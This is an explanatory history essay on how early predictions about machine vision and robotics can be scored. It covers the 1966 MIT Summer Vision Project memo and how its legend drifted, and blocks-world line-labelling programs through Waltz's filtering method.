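# Predictions about machine perception and physical skill, from the 1966 Summer Vision Project to Moravec's paradox

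## How can old predictions about seeing and moving machines be scored?

Machine perception is the conversion of raw sensor data, such as an image or a sound, into a description of what is there. Sensorimotor skill is the use of sensor data to control a body or vehicle, as in walking, grasping or driving. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have pursued both since the field took shape in the 1950s, and researchers, companies and journalists have been predicting since then when machines would master them. Many of the predicted machines did not arrive on time, and some came decades late. In the 1980s, Hans Moravec and several other roboticists concluded that machines reach adult performance at reasoning more easily than they reach a one-year-old's perception and mobility, a claim now called Moravec's paradox.

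Judging whether a prediction failed, and by how much, requires knowing exactly what the machine was supposed to do and whether a single laboratory success counts. Popular histories tend to leave out these details.

### What a computer gets from a camera

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. A camera that divides its view into 256 rows of 256 points produces 65,536 numbers, each recording the brightness of one point. None of them indicates whether its point belongs to a cup, a table or a shadow. If each number can take 256 values, the picture occupies 524,288 bits. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the memory of the IBM 701, an early mass-produced computer, as 73,728 bits, so one such picture would have filled it seven times over. Later machines had more memory, but for decades research robots ran on computers that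 executed about a million instructions per second. Moravec (2000) recalls in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that on those computers a single image crammed the memory, just scanning it took seconds, and serious analysis took hours.

Variation between images of the same object is a greater difficulty than storage. Suppose a program checks whether there is a cup on the table by comparing the brightness of each point in a new picture with the same point in a stored picture of the cup. If the cup moves a hand's width to the left, points that showed china now show wood. Moving the lamp closer makes most points brighter, and turning the cup can hide its handle. *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human* explains that one object can cast an infinite number of light patterns on the eye, depending on its distance, position, lighting, angle and background,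 and that the chance of its producing the same image twice is close to zero.

A better method is to look for edges, the places where brightness jumps between neighbouring points. A cup's rim makes such a jump, but so do its shadow and a stripe painted on its glaze, and a white rim against a white wall may make none. The brightness values alone don't show what caused each jump, so the program also needs knowledge of cups, light and surfaces. People identify the causes in about a tenth of a second without noticing.

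### Sense, plan, act

A robot also has to act on what it sees. Early computer-controlled robots typically did this in a fixed order: sense, plan, act. First, programs turned the camera picture into a description, for instance that a large block stood between the robot and the door. A planning program then searched for a series of actions that would lead from that situation to the goal, such as going left around the block and then straight on. Finally, the motors carried out the plan, and the robot took another picture.

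The robot Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in California around 1970, fits the scheme well. It identified large blocks in television images, reasoned about them, and chose its actions after millions of calculations. Moravec contrasts it with the electronic "tortoises" that the psychologist William Grey Walter built around 1950. Two or three signals from the tortoises' light and touch sensors switched their motors more or less directly, without an intermediate description or plan.

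When the work is divided this way, the planner relies only on a description of the world, so if the sensing programs miss a block, even a faultless plan can drive the robot into it. The division also made the whole problem look closer to solved than it was, because planning resembles chess and theorem proving, where programs were already having some success.

Around 1960 there were decent reasons to expect seeing to be easier for machines than reasoning. Computers were doing the arithmetic of thousands of clerks, and in 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected one to be world chess champion within ten years, a forecast recorded by Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions back to their original texts. Chess also seemed harder than seeing because few people play it well, while nearly everyone can find a cup. Armstrong and colleagues, reading the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth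 summer workshop that gave AI its name, conclude that its authors trusted the human sense of which tasks are hard and had no evidence to make them doubt it, though Armstrong and colleagues concede that reconstructing unstated reasons is partly subjective. It probably did not help that the people working on reasoning and the people working on pictures had drifted apart. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the division between problem-solving and recognition, which split AI from pattern recognition, to 1955–1965. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Simon as saying that "Everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level", which is about the time it takes to recognise one's mother.

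### Four kinds of statement

Quotations from this period are of at least four kinds, and failure means something different for each. Later writers often list them together as though all were forecasts.

A project goal states what a group will try to do. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) gave student workers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the task of building "a significant part of a visual system". Missing such a goal shows that the work was harder than its planners hoped, but not that they had expected to succeed. Armstrong and colleagues put the Dartmouth proposal in a similar class called plans, which are claims that a certain result will follow if someone carries out certain steps. Such a claim cannot be scored if nobody carries out the steps.

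Funding proposals are unusually useful for scoring because they may have to be specific, although their authors also have a motive to sound confident. In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, Minsky and Papert (1973) told the US Defense Department's research agency that they meant to give a computer with eyes and hands an order in ordinary English to find a defective diode on a circuit board and replace it. The computer would have no prior knowledge of that board, the board would carry no special marks, and the English would follow no hidden format. Minsky and Papert declined to date their milestones individually, but wrote that they would be "surprised if any of them took as much as three years", a soft forecast with a deadline in mid-1976.

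The best-known dated forecast is Simon's, from 1960, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, including some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was predicting human-level AI at all. That seems to read too much into the context. Simon was making an economic point about which jobs it would pay least to automate, but he also claimed that machines would be technically able to do all of them by 1980, and that was wrong. The passage does show that Simon, the man most often quoted for overconfidence, had a fair idea of which jobs would be automated last.

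A press claim is a journalist's account of what someone expects. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy had shown the embryo of a computer that it expected would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself" and be conscious. The machine was the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks. Mitchell rightly treats the report as an early case of overconfidence about AI, but the report alone does not establish what the perceptron's inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, had predicted. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine is less reliable. In it, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted the MIT researcher Marvin Minsky as promising that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found the article full of errors, including a reference to "Ronald" Turing,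 and cites a complaint by Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach, that Darrach described demonstrations he never saw. Minsky's later account of what he had believed in 1970 also deserves some caution, because it rests on memory. The quotation should therefore be recorded as *Life*'s claim, along with Minsky's denial.

Moravec's paradox sets no date and concerns the relative difficulty of whole classes of task, so it should be tested by the order in which machines become able to do those tasks.

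### The scoring rules

A task falls when a machine does it at a stated human level. To score a prediction that a task would fall, one has to answer five questions:

1. What exactly did the author claim?
2. By when?
3. Under what conditions?
4. Did the task fall in demonstration or in deployment?
5. How late was it?

Many old forecasts are worded too vaguely to score. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's attempt to learn from past forecasts, gives the example of a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear how many services count as "many", or whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would qualify. Such a forecast can be scored only if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. Where the wording is merely loose, Armstrong and colleagues recommend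 extracting the most reasonable testable version, without broadening claims one dislikes or narrowing claims one favours. They also insist on using the text as published at the time, not the author's later clarifications, because people misremember their own failed predictions as successes.

A fair deadline for a prediction is the latest date its wording allows. A machine promised in 1970 in "three to eight years" is due by 1978. A goal with no date can't be scored as late, even if it is never met.

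Sceptics' forecasts also need scoring. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has published dated predictions since 2018, labels each one "no earlier than" a certain year or "by" a certain year. A "no earlier than" forecast is safer than naming the exact year, because it fails only if the machine arrives early and remains correct if the machine never arrives. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks marked as correct his forecast that a robot able to give old people several kinds of physical help would come no earlier than 2028, but added that it was much further away than that.

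Conditions matter most when a task has an easy version and a hard one. A closed domain has a fixed set of possible situations, while unforeseen ones keep occurring in an open domain such as a family home. Moravec reports that by 2000 some factory robots had worked for years without a fault, but only on prearranged routes. A shifted bar code or a blocked corridor could confuse robots of this kind. Similarly, success in a staged home does not fulfil a forecast about real ones. Brooks, one of whose companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, complains that the "homes" in recent films of humanoid robots are sets with wide, clear walkways and no people.

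Picture tests can mislead in the same way. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) tested a crude model of an early stage of the brain's visual processing on a standard set of "natural" images. The model should have done badly, but it beat the best recognition systems of the day. A high score on that set was therefore poor evidence that a system could recognise objects in the world.

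A demonstration is a task done under chosen conditions, and deployment, which can come decades later, is the same task done routinely for users. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich. In 2026 he was riding in a driverless taxi in San Francisco, though the fleet was still tiny compared with the city's other traffic. In the slides for *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) gives a rule of thumb that a robot technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after the laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each further nine. Moravec likewise found that commercial mobile robots used techniques about a decade after they first appeared in experiments. Both men are generalising from their own trade, and Brooks's slides give no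 data for the rule, but the reliability that customers want makes a long gap plausible. Moravec's buyers returned robots that made a mistake after a flawless month but tolerated those that went six months without one. At 99.9% reliability, a robot that does a hundred jobs a day fails about every ten days, whereas lasting six months requires about 18,000 jobs in a row without a mistake.

Each score includes the date the ability was demonstrated and the date it was deployed. If the forecaster did not say which they meant, both dates count.

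When a technology arrives in a somewhat different form from the one predicted, the sensible course is to record the date and state the difference. Brooks (2026) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that "self driving car" originally meant a car with no driver, either on board or remote, and usually one that a family would own. It now means a taxi service, and Waymo, the leading American one, has staff who can send instructions remotely when a car's software can't resolve a situation. Brooks now counts such services when he scores his own forecast that fifty large US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, which makes the forecast easier to refute. Not all forecasters score themselves so strictly. Armstrong and colleagues report that when volunteers checked the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment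 of them proved very inaccurate.

A prediction's lateness is the time between the predicted date and the date the task was achieved. For a task not achieved by December 2026, counting to that month gives a minimum. Lateness does not measure the forecaster's skill because, as Open Philanthropy notes, old forecasts rarely came with probabilities and there is usually no simple rival method to compare them with. Famous predictions are also a poor sample, because people tend to quote the ones that failed badly or proved surprisingly accurate.

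### An invented example

Take a hypothetical case. In 1968 an engineer wrote, "By 1980 a machine will clear the tables of a busy restaurant as well as a waiter does." The same week a newspaper ran the headline "Robot waiters in five years". In 1979 a laboratory machine lifted six identical white cups off marked spots on a black table. In 1996 another machine cleared ordinary crockery in a working restaurant for one evening, as well as a waiter would, with its builders standing by. Since 2019 a chain has used such machines daily in forty branches, and when one gets stuck, a person in a distant office takes control of its arm.

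The engineer's sentence is a dated forecast, precise enough to score and due at the end of 1980. The machine of 1979 met the date but not the conditions, because a busy restaurant is an open domain, where diners leave telephones under napkins and coats over chairs. A machine first did the task in a demonstration in 1996, sixteen years late, and in deployment in 2019, thirty-nine years late, if help from a distant office is allowed. If the engineer meant a machine working alone, no deployed machine has done it yet, and the forecast is at least forty-six years late. The headline's forecast was due in 1973, and that date counts against the newspaper unless someone finds that the engineer supplied it.

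## Did MIT really plan to solve vision in the summer of 1966?

MIT's written plan for the summer of 1966 survives, and it only partly supports the best-known story about early computer vision. In that story, Marvin Minsky told an undergraduate to spend the summer connecting a camera to a computer and getting the computer to describe what it saw. People usually tell it to show how badly the pioneers of AI underestimated perception. Seymour Papert, who ran the AI group with Minsky, issued the plan as an internal memo on July 7. It covered a short list of objects and divided the work among eleven people, but its timetable was still far too optimistic.

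### The goals for July and August

Papert wanted to use the group's summer workers well. Vision suited this aim because people could work on parts of the problem separately, and the combined result might still be "a real landmark" in pattern recognition. The program would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", a step Papert called figure-ground analysis. It would also describe the shape and surface of each region. Papert considered these two steps inseparable in practice, since a program can hardly pick out an object without examining shapes and surfaces. The final goal was object identification, which meant naming each object by matching it with a vocabulary of known ones.

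In July the scenes would contain only balls, bricks and cylinders. No object would overlap another, each face would have a uniform colour or texture, and the background would be plain. In August the group would add complicated backgrounds and use objects of the same shapes with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing and coloured bands, or a cylindrical battery. The group would then move on to "objects like tools, cups, etc."

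A cigarette pack is much harder than a plain brick for a program that looks for uniform faces, although a person sees little difference beyond the printing. The lettering breaks one face into dozens of patches, each with its own colour and border, and the program has to work out that they all lie on the same flat surface. A cup's hollow and handle add further difficulties.

The August goals were looser than the July goal. Papert fixed the structure of the work only until some point in July and invited everyone to help decide what the second phase should be.

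### How the program was supposed to work

The project's camera was an image dissector, a tube that measures the light at whichever points the computer selects. It would take three readings at each point through different colour filters. Speciner, with some help from Gosper, was to turn the readings into surface properties. For instance, the ratio of two filtered readings gives an indication of colour and changes little if the lamp moves closer. Simpson's programs would then choose the properties that best suited the scene.

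Sussman's program would then look for connected regions where the chosen property stayed roughly constant, such as the cylinder's top and side. Lamport's program would keep track of the regions found so far and call for more until it had accounted for enough of the picture. For each region the computer would store a list of properties, including size, boundary and neighbours. Papert considered it original to start from surfaces instead of lines.

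Next, the program would scan each region again in finer detail and trace its outline. Sussman would write this part in consultation with Greenblatt and Gosper. Limiting the fine scan to small areas would save memory. Maguire and Arnold (1967), in *Intelligent robots*, a report for the trade magazine *Electronics*, put the camera's resolution at 1,000 by 1,000 points and the computer's planned extra memory at a little over 260,000 words. At one word per point, a full picture would have needed almost four times that much.

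White, Geffner and Simpson would cut each outline into segments and label them. The top of the cylinder has a single smooth, convex outline. The outline of its side consists of a straight line, a convex curve, another straight line and a concave curve, with opposite segments parallel. Benjamin and Speciner would add shading, highlights and changes in texture.

The last part, identification, went to Henneman, Guzman and Sussman. It would use a list of rules, each made up of a pattern and an action. Whenever a region's property list matched a rule's pattern, the program would carry out the action, which could change the list or run a longer program written in CONVERT, a pattern-matching language that Guzman had helped to develop. The description of the cylinder's outline would serve as one such pattern. Papert chose this form so that the group could easily add rules. If the earlier stages worked,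 a new kind of object would need little more than a new description, which may explain why recognizing cups seemed feasible in August.

Seven of the eleven people appear in the July 1, 1966 personnel lists of Project MAC, the MIT computing programme that included the AI group. Only one of the seven, Sussman, was an undergraduate. Gosper, Henneman and Lamport were research staff, Geffner and Guzman were research assistants, and Greenblatt was a technical assistant. The four who are not listed may have been hired for the summer.

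### How the story drifted

Later versions omit most of these details. In the caption to the xkcd web comic *Tasks*, Minsky assigns "a couple of undergrads" to program a computer to identify objects in a scene and expects them to solve the problem by the end of the summer. In *50 years of computer vision*, an email to a laboratory mailing list in Santa Barbara, Sweeney (2016) describes the task as recognising objects in an image and marvels that anyone thought it simple enough for undergraduates. Gihan Jayatilaka, in a blog entry of September 2023, says Papert planned to solve most of the open problems in computer vision that summer. The tutorial site LearnOpenCV (2025) also names Papert as the professor, but goes back to the "straightforward" project of attaching a camera to a computer and teaching it to describe what it sees.

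Sweeney and Jayatilaka both pointed their readers to the memo, so access to it evidently doesn't always stop people from repeating the story. None of the four versions mentions the plain backgrounds or the ban on overlapping objects.

The detail about connecting a camera is wrong in any case, because by July 1966 the group already had two cameras working with its computer. In Project MAC's progress report for the year to July 1966, Minsky described two finished demonstrations, in which a mechanical arm guided by a camera caught a thrown ball and picked up a cube from a table. Catching the ball required no analysis of shape, since the ball was a small moving spot that stood out from its surroundings.

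Minsky apparently disputed the story as well. The computer vision researcher Matthew Turk wrote in a reply to Sweeney that Minsky had once told a class Turk was in that the group was "not so naïve" and that the memo described one specific early project. According to Turk, Minsky's group put Sussman in charge to bring in fresh eyes and "shake things up a bit". The story's lone undergraduate probably comes from Sussman's role, since Papert's memo names him as coordinator of the project's meetings.

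This is one person's memory of another person's memory, and Minsky had an obvious interest in not looking naive. In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, written in 1983 for a reissue of the laboratory's early memos, he admitted that his memory was "as treacherous as anyone's". The same essay describes the memos as informal, "little more than half-baked schemes" written down for others to use, which is a good reason not to treat Papert's memo as a considered forecast.

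Minsky's own writing from 1966 is better evidence, and it mostly supports Turk's account. In the Project MAC report, Minsky called the analysis of real three-dimensional scenes the most difficult problem facing the group and expected it to take up most of their attention "for an indefinite period". He was therefore not expecting to finish with vision by September, although he also wrote that a "first-generation system for seeing" should be in operation that fall. The two statements are compatible if the first system only had to handle simple solids, as Papert's July goal suggests.

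### What came of each goal

At least some of the programs were written. *Summer Vision Programs* (Lamport, 1966), from that October, describes them in 25 pages. The description starts from a square array of numbers that already represents the scene, so getting a usable picture from the camera was a separate problem. Leslie Lamport, who later became famous for his work on distributed computing, recalled in a note on the document that he wrote Lisp code for a vision project that summer. He had no memory of the document itself and judged it to be of no technical interest.

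Guzman also tested part of the identification step. *A Primitive Recognizer of Figures in a Scene*, his memo in the same series as Lamport's, describes a program written in CONVERT that searched a scene for objects that fitted a symbolic model, much as Papert had proposed. But someone had to enter the scene in symbolic form first, so the program did not extract it from an image, and Guzman claimed only partial success.

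Papert's memo proposed a research program, not a product, so a laboratory demonstration is enough to meet its goals. In May 1967 Minsky told Maguire and Arnold that the machine could so far only stack identical blocks. It told the blocks from the background and located them for the arm by looking for lines. A method that started from colour and texture, as Papert's plan did, was still being programmed. According to MIT Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see* (1968), the system that the group demonstrated in spring 1968 recognised blocks of various sizes and shapes, and could sort them by size or build the highest possible tower from them. The group therefore met the brick part of the July goal less than two years late, although work on colour and texture was still in progress.

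Even plain bricks produced messy images. Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969) describes a camera scan of three dull white cubes against a dark background. Besides the outer edges, the brightness readings showed a highlight along the front edge of one cube, a reflection of another cube in its top, a crack, two shadow boundaries and a spot of dirt. Some real edges between faces of the same colour gave only small signals. One of the group's programs looked for uniform regions first, as Sussman's was supposed to, but Minsky and Papert reported many problems in turning the region boundaries into useful lines.

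Balls and cylinders took longer. In May 1967 Minsky planned to tackle curved blocks next, but the complete chain of programs that the group had by 1969 recognised wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks. A separate program by Berthold Horn could reconstruct the shape of a ball from its shading if the ball was a single colour and the light came from a compact source. But it assumed that the object was a ball, which the 1966 program was supposed to determine. In the 1973 funding proposal, Minsky and Papert still described the vision system's domain as "blocks with plane surfaces". After seven years, the group's main system had not fully met the goal for July 1966.

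The same proposal lists curves, highlights, colours, stripes and shadows among the things the system would have to learn to handle, because electronic components have them. Batteries and cigarette packs have them too, so in 1973 the group had still not achieved the first August extension, at least as a general ability.

Tools and cups are harder to score because Papert did not specify how many kinds the program should recognise or how varied the pictures would be. Recognising a few particular cups under fixed lighting would have been much easier than recognising any cup in an ordinary room. The group had done neither by the August deadline. The closest work in the 1969 report is a system Lawrence Krakauer was developing for scenes such as a bowl of fruit. It used highlights to distinguish shiny surfaces from dull ones and to guess which patches belonged to the same object. The broader goal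 was not met until the 2010s. The big advance came in 2012, about forty-six years after the deadline, with neural networks that had learned from large collections of labelled photographs.

### How naive was the plan?

The group did not plan to solve vision in a summer. Starting with plain bricks was sensible, and being a year or two late with them is ordinary for research. The plan was naive in expecting to move from bricks in July to objects like cups in August. Papert intended to get a simple version working and then elaborate on it, as if a cup were a somewhat more complicated cylinder. But the methods that handled blocks depended on straight edges and flat faces, which cups don't have.

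Minsky made a similar mistake about the kind of difficulty involved. In the 1966 Project MAC report, he called the problem difficult "in an engineering sense rather than a theoretical one" and blamed earlier failures on researchers who had tried isolated techniques where a large system was needed. On this view, the necessary techniques more or less existed, and someone had to combine them.

By 1969 Minsky and Papert considered most past attempts at scene analysis "rather fruitless" because the programs worked in a fixed series of stages, from cleaning up the picture to finding edges, grouping them and naming the objects. Each stage passed its mistakes on to the next, and a program often could not decide whether something was an edge without already knowing a good deal about the scene. Their example was a program that analyses a room without knowing what a picture frame is. The 1966 plan had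 some protection against these problems, since its rules could call on any part of the system, but it followed the same basic order that they now criticised. Their new remedy was to let later stages send guesses back to earlier ones for checking.

Minsky had become more careful about forecasts, too. In 1968 he told MIT Technology Review that "we do not like to predict how far artificial intelligence can be carried" with current ideas. His caution did not last, and the 1973 proposal set a three-year limit.

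## How did programs interpret scenes of blocks, and why did they stall there?

While MIT's camera system worked poorly on real bricks, related research on drawings of them progressed quickly. It dealt with plain, flat-faced solids on a uniform background, a setting researchers now call the blocks world. Most of the programs started from a line drawing, so a person or another program had already reduced the camera's brightness readings to straight lines. The programs only had to work out which solids the lines depicted. By 1972 one program could do this for crowded scenes with shadows, and its author expected to move on to furniture and tools.

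### Stored solids and linked faces

The program described in Roberts's MIT doctoral thesis, *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (1963), searched a photograph for sharp changes in brightness, joined them into lines, and tried to fit stored models of a few simple solids to those lines. It could stretch, turn and shift a model until the model's edges fell on the lines. A good fit also supplied the edges that the camera could not see. But the program could interpret only solids built from its stored models.

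Guzman, who took part in the 1966 summer project, wrote a program called SEE that did not use stored models. His thesis, *Computer Recognition of Three-Dimensional Objects in a Visual Scene* (Guzman-Arenas, 1968), described how SEE relied mainly on the shapes of junctions, the points where lines meet. At a fork, which looks like a Y, the three surrounding regions are probably faces of one solid, so SEE linked each region to the other two. At an arrow, it linked only the two regions on either side of the shaft. A T usually appears where one solid partly hides another, so SEE treated it as evidence against linking the region above the crossbar to those below.

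SEE then merged regions joined by at least two strong links, so one accidental link was not enough to fuse two solids. It used looser rules for the regions left over. The program correctly separated many heaps of partly hidden blocks, including shapes it had no description of, but a small change to a scene could make it fail. It found every solid in one row of blocks, but when Guzman-Arenas added another block at the end, it overlooked a cube in the middle.

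In *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows* (1972), Waltz explained that SEE made such errors because it had only one interpretation for each type of junction, the most likely one in scenes without shadows. He considered SEE worthless for scenes with shadows, and pointed out that it would divide any drawing into solids, even one that no real scene could produce.

### Labelling a single block

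In 1971 David Huffman in the United States and Max Clowes in Britain separately published a stricter method. They asked what kind of edge each line could represent, instead of guessing which regions belonged together. A convex line is an edge that points towards the viewer, with both faces visible. A concave line is a fold like the one between a wall and a floor. An occluding line is an edge that hides what is behind it. It needs two labels because the nearer surface can be on either side. Each line therefore has four possible labels.

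An L-shaped junction has two lines, so it would have 16 labellings if its lines could take any label. A fork, an arrow or a T has three lines and would have 64. That makes 208 in all, but very few of them can occur in a picture of real solids. According to Varley (2005), in *Problems For Line Labelling*, the count is 18 if exactly three edges meet at every corner. (The figure often given is twelve, which leaves out the Ts and treats rotated versions of a fork as one.)

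A drawing of a single block, seen from above one corner, shows how much this helps. Six of its nine lines form the outline, and the other three run from a fork in the middle to the outline. Each of those three ends as the shaft of an arrow, and the three arrows alternate with three Ls around the outline. If each line could take any of the four labels, there would be 4⁹, or 262,144, ways to label the drawing.

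The catalog allows the following labellings at these junctions:

- **Arrow:** a convex shaft with two occluding barbs, the solid lying on the shaft's side of them; a convex shaft with two concave barbs; or a concave shaft with two convex barbs.
- **Fork:** three convex lines; three concave lines; or one concave and two occluding lines, in any of three positions.
- **L:** two occluding lines, with the nearer surface either inside or outside the angle; one concave and one occluding line, with the nearer surface inside; or one convex and one occluding line, with the nearer surface outside. The last two each come in two versions, depending on which line is which.

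A line must have the same label at both ends. Every outline line runs from an arrow to an L, and no arrow labelling has an occluding barb with the nearer surface outside the block. Three of the six L labellings include such a line, so they are ruled out. The other three contain no convex lines, so the outline has none either, which rules out the arrow labelling with convex barbs. Both remaining arrow labellings have a convex shaft, so all three inner lines are convex, and only one of the five fork labellings fits.

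| Junction | Number in the drawing | Conceivable labellings | Physically possible | Left after comparing neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 3 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| Arrow | 3 | 64 | 3 | 2 |
| Fork | 1 | 64 | 5 | 1 |
| T | 0 | 64 | 4 | – |

The program has settled the inner edges by comparing neighbours, without trying a single complete labelling. Four labellings of the whole drawing remain, and all make sense. In one, the entire outline is occluding and the block hangs free. In the other three, one of the block's hidden faces touches a table underneath, a wall behind it on the left, or a wall behind it on the right. If the program knows that the outline separates the block from a distant background, only the first labelling remains.

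Unlike SEE, the method can also reject a drawing. If no labelling fits, the lines cannot depict solids of this type. But Varley notes that Huffman later showed drawings that have a legal labelling even though no solid could match them.

### Waltz's filter

Waltz added labels for shadows and for cracks, the lines between blocks that lie flush against each other. Shadows help resolve the kind of ambiguity that the single block leaves open. A shadow's edge can meet the edge that casts it only if the block touches the surface the shadow falls on, so a shadow that starts at the foot of a block shows that the block is standing on the table.

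Each label also recorded whether the regions on either side were lit, in another object's shadow or turned away from the light, and how the edge could divide one object from another. The lists grew long, and a fork alone had almost 3,000 possible labellings. Waltz's colleague Mark Dowson had already tried a much smaller set with a search program that labelled one junction at a time and backed up whenever it met a contradiction. Even on the simplest scenes, the program used huge amounts of memory and produced many complete labellings that differed in only a line or two.

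Waltz therefore wrote a filter to shorten the lists before the search began. It gave a junction all the labellings that its shape and surroundings allowed, then removed any that had no match at a neighbouring junction. Each removal could leave a labelling at the next junction without a match, so the filter checked there too and continued outward until nothing more changed. It always stopped, because it started with a finite number of labellings and only removed them. The order in which it processed the junctions did not affect the result.

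Waltz was "amazed to find" that in the first few scenes the filter alone left one label for each line. In more complicated scenes it left a few lines undecided, including some that Waltz could not decide himself. The search that was meant to follow the filter was largely unnecessary.

A longer list of labels made the problem easier because neighbouring junctions were less likely to match by chance. With only a few labels, two junctions match on a line whenever both allow it to be concave. Waltz's scheme had about twenty kinds of concave edge, and both junctions had to allow the same kind, including the same lighting on each side of the line. Waltz had spent some time trying to reduce the labels to a manageable number, and concluded that this had been a mistake.

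The filter was also fast. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of lines, because removing a label on one solid seldom affected the labels on another. The effects usually stopped at a T-junction, where the label of the crossbar barely limits the possible labels of the line that ends there.

### What the researchers expected next

Waltz made two undated forecasts. He wrote that there "should be no particular problem" with cylinders, spheres and cones. He also expected programs to be able to handle scenes with furniture, tools and household articles if they replaced each object with a simplified envelope that kept its general form. He added that this had to wait until programs could reconstruct the hidden parts of a scene.

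MIT's funding proposals were more ambitious. Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, named three goals: analysing a desk top littered with books, pens and telephones, running an assembly line where parts did not need exact positions, and guiding a vehicle through unfamiliar terrain. They conceded that existing systems worked well only in scenes that were "artificially and geometrically clean", and that textures were still barely understood.

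To get from clean scenes to cluttered ones, they proposed building on their 1969 idea of letting later stages send guesses back to earlier ones, which they now called heterarchy. The line-finding program could make suggestions too. For example, a line that faded gradually might be a reflection in a shiny surface, which could help identify the object. Each program would flag possible errors in its input, suggest work for other programs, and use an "excuse message" to report why it had failed. A central program would choose which suggestions to follow.

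They had some evidence that this helped. A system by Arnold Griffith began with a cautious search that often missed real lines but rarely reported false ones. It then checked whether the lines formed reasonable shapes, and applied slower, more sensitive tests only where a line seemed to be missing. Minsky and Papert had explained in their 1969 progress report that such a system might have to check tens of proposed lines instead of thousands, and that confirming a line in a known place takes much less work than finding it without knowing where to look.

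The desk-top goal had no deadline. Like Papert's goal of recognising cups, it was not met until the neural networks of the 2010s, which did not label lines. A method for simple curved solids came sooner. In 1987, fifteen years after Waltz's thesis, Jitendra Malik published a scheme for labelling drawings of curved objects, though it too assumed a clean drawing.

Heterarchy is harder to judge. Yoshiaki Shirai wrote a heterarchical program for flat-faced solids at MIT in 1972. But *The Binford-Horn Line-Finder* (Horn, 1971) described a program that turned camera images into line drawings without any higher-level understanding of blocks, and the memo still described it that way when Horn revised it in December 1973. Minsky and Papert were right that mistakes accumulate when each stage works alone, but their remedy was limited by the knowledge built into the higher-level programs, which was mostly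 about blocks. Assuming that edges are straight and parallel helps a program find the missing edge of a brick, but not the edge of a crumpled coat. The vision theorist David Marr later argued that the early stages of seeing needed much less of this specialised knowledge.

### Why the methods did not carry over

The labelling programs needed almost perfect drawings. If a line-finder misses one of the block's three inner lines, the fork in the middle becomes an L, and so does the arrow at the other end of the missing line. Every L in the catalog includes at least one occluding line. But the two lines still meeting in the middle are the shafts of the other two arrows, and a shaft is never occluding. No labelling fits the drawing, even though the line-finder found eight of the nine lines.

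Waltz knew about this problem and added junctions with missing lines to the lists, but only the most common ones, and none with a line missing from the outer boundary of the scene. If more than a few other lines were missing, the program generally reported that it could not label the scene. Waltz took this as a sign of the program's power, since it would have found the right labels if they had been on the list. That is reasonable, but every entry added to allow for bad drawings also gives the filter another possibility to eliminate, and with a list that allowed for every mistake, the filter would eliminate very little.

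Real line-finders made such mistakes all the time. MIT's program missed short lines, which could merge separate junctions into one, and treated lines that only nearly lined up as continuous. Minsky and Papert called the history of edge-finding programs "long and inconclusive". Junctions were also hard to identify. *Line Labeling and Junction Labeling*, a later paper on labelling real grey-scale images, points out that the classic methods depended critically on knowing beforehand whether a junction was a T, a fork or an arrow, and that these can look very similar in a camera image.

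Giving a program more information about the objects was one way to make it tolerate bad lines. Gilbert Falk's program, described in his 1970 Stanford dissertation, *Computer Interpretation of Imperfect Line Data as a Three-Dimensional Scene*, used models of the solids that could appear in a scene. Like Roberts's program, it could interpret only objects it had models for, which was adequate for a robot stacking blocks in a laboratory but not for one working in a kitchen.

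The programs depended just as much on flat faces. A drawing of a ball is a single closed curve without junctions, so a catalog of junctions can't be used to interpret it. None of the labels described the lines that form the two sides of a cylinder. Those lines mark where the surface curves out of sight rather than edges of the object, and they move across the surface when the viewer moves.

There was also no label for a line printed on a surface. Every line had to be labeled as an edge, a crack or a shadow, which ruled out printed objects such as the cigarette pack in Papert's 1966 plan.

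Even with perfect drawings of flat-faced solids, the method works well only while the list of possible junctions is short. Varley, who wanted computers to turn engineers' sketches into solid models, shows that the number of possible forks rises from 5 to 32 out of 64 when four edges can meet at a corner, as at the tip of a square pyramid. Neighbouring junctions then rule out much less, and a drawing usually has many legal labellings, from which the program still has to choose the best. Corners with six or eight edges make the problem worse, and they occur on ordinary objects such as screwdrivers.

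Filtering had worked because Waltz could list nearly everything that might appear at a corner in the blocks world. Nobody could write such a list for a desk top. Waltz's result was therefore strong evidence that programs could interpret clean drawings of blocks, but it gave little reason to expect that they would go on to interpret scenes with furniture.

### The filter after the blocks world

The filter also works on problems that have nothing to do with lines or solids, because it needs only a set of unknowns, a list of possible values for each, and rules about which values can go together. In 1977 Alan Mackworth, who had worked with Clowes on interpreting pictures, described it in this general form, and computer scientists now call the condition it enforces arc consistency.

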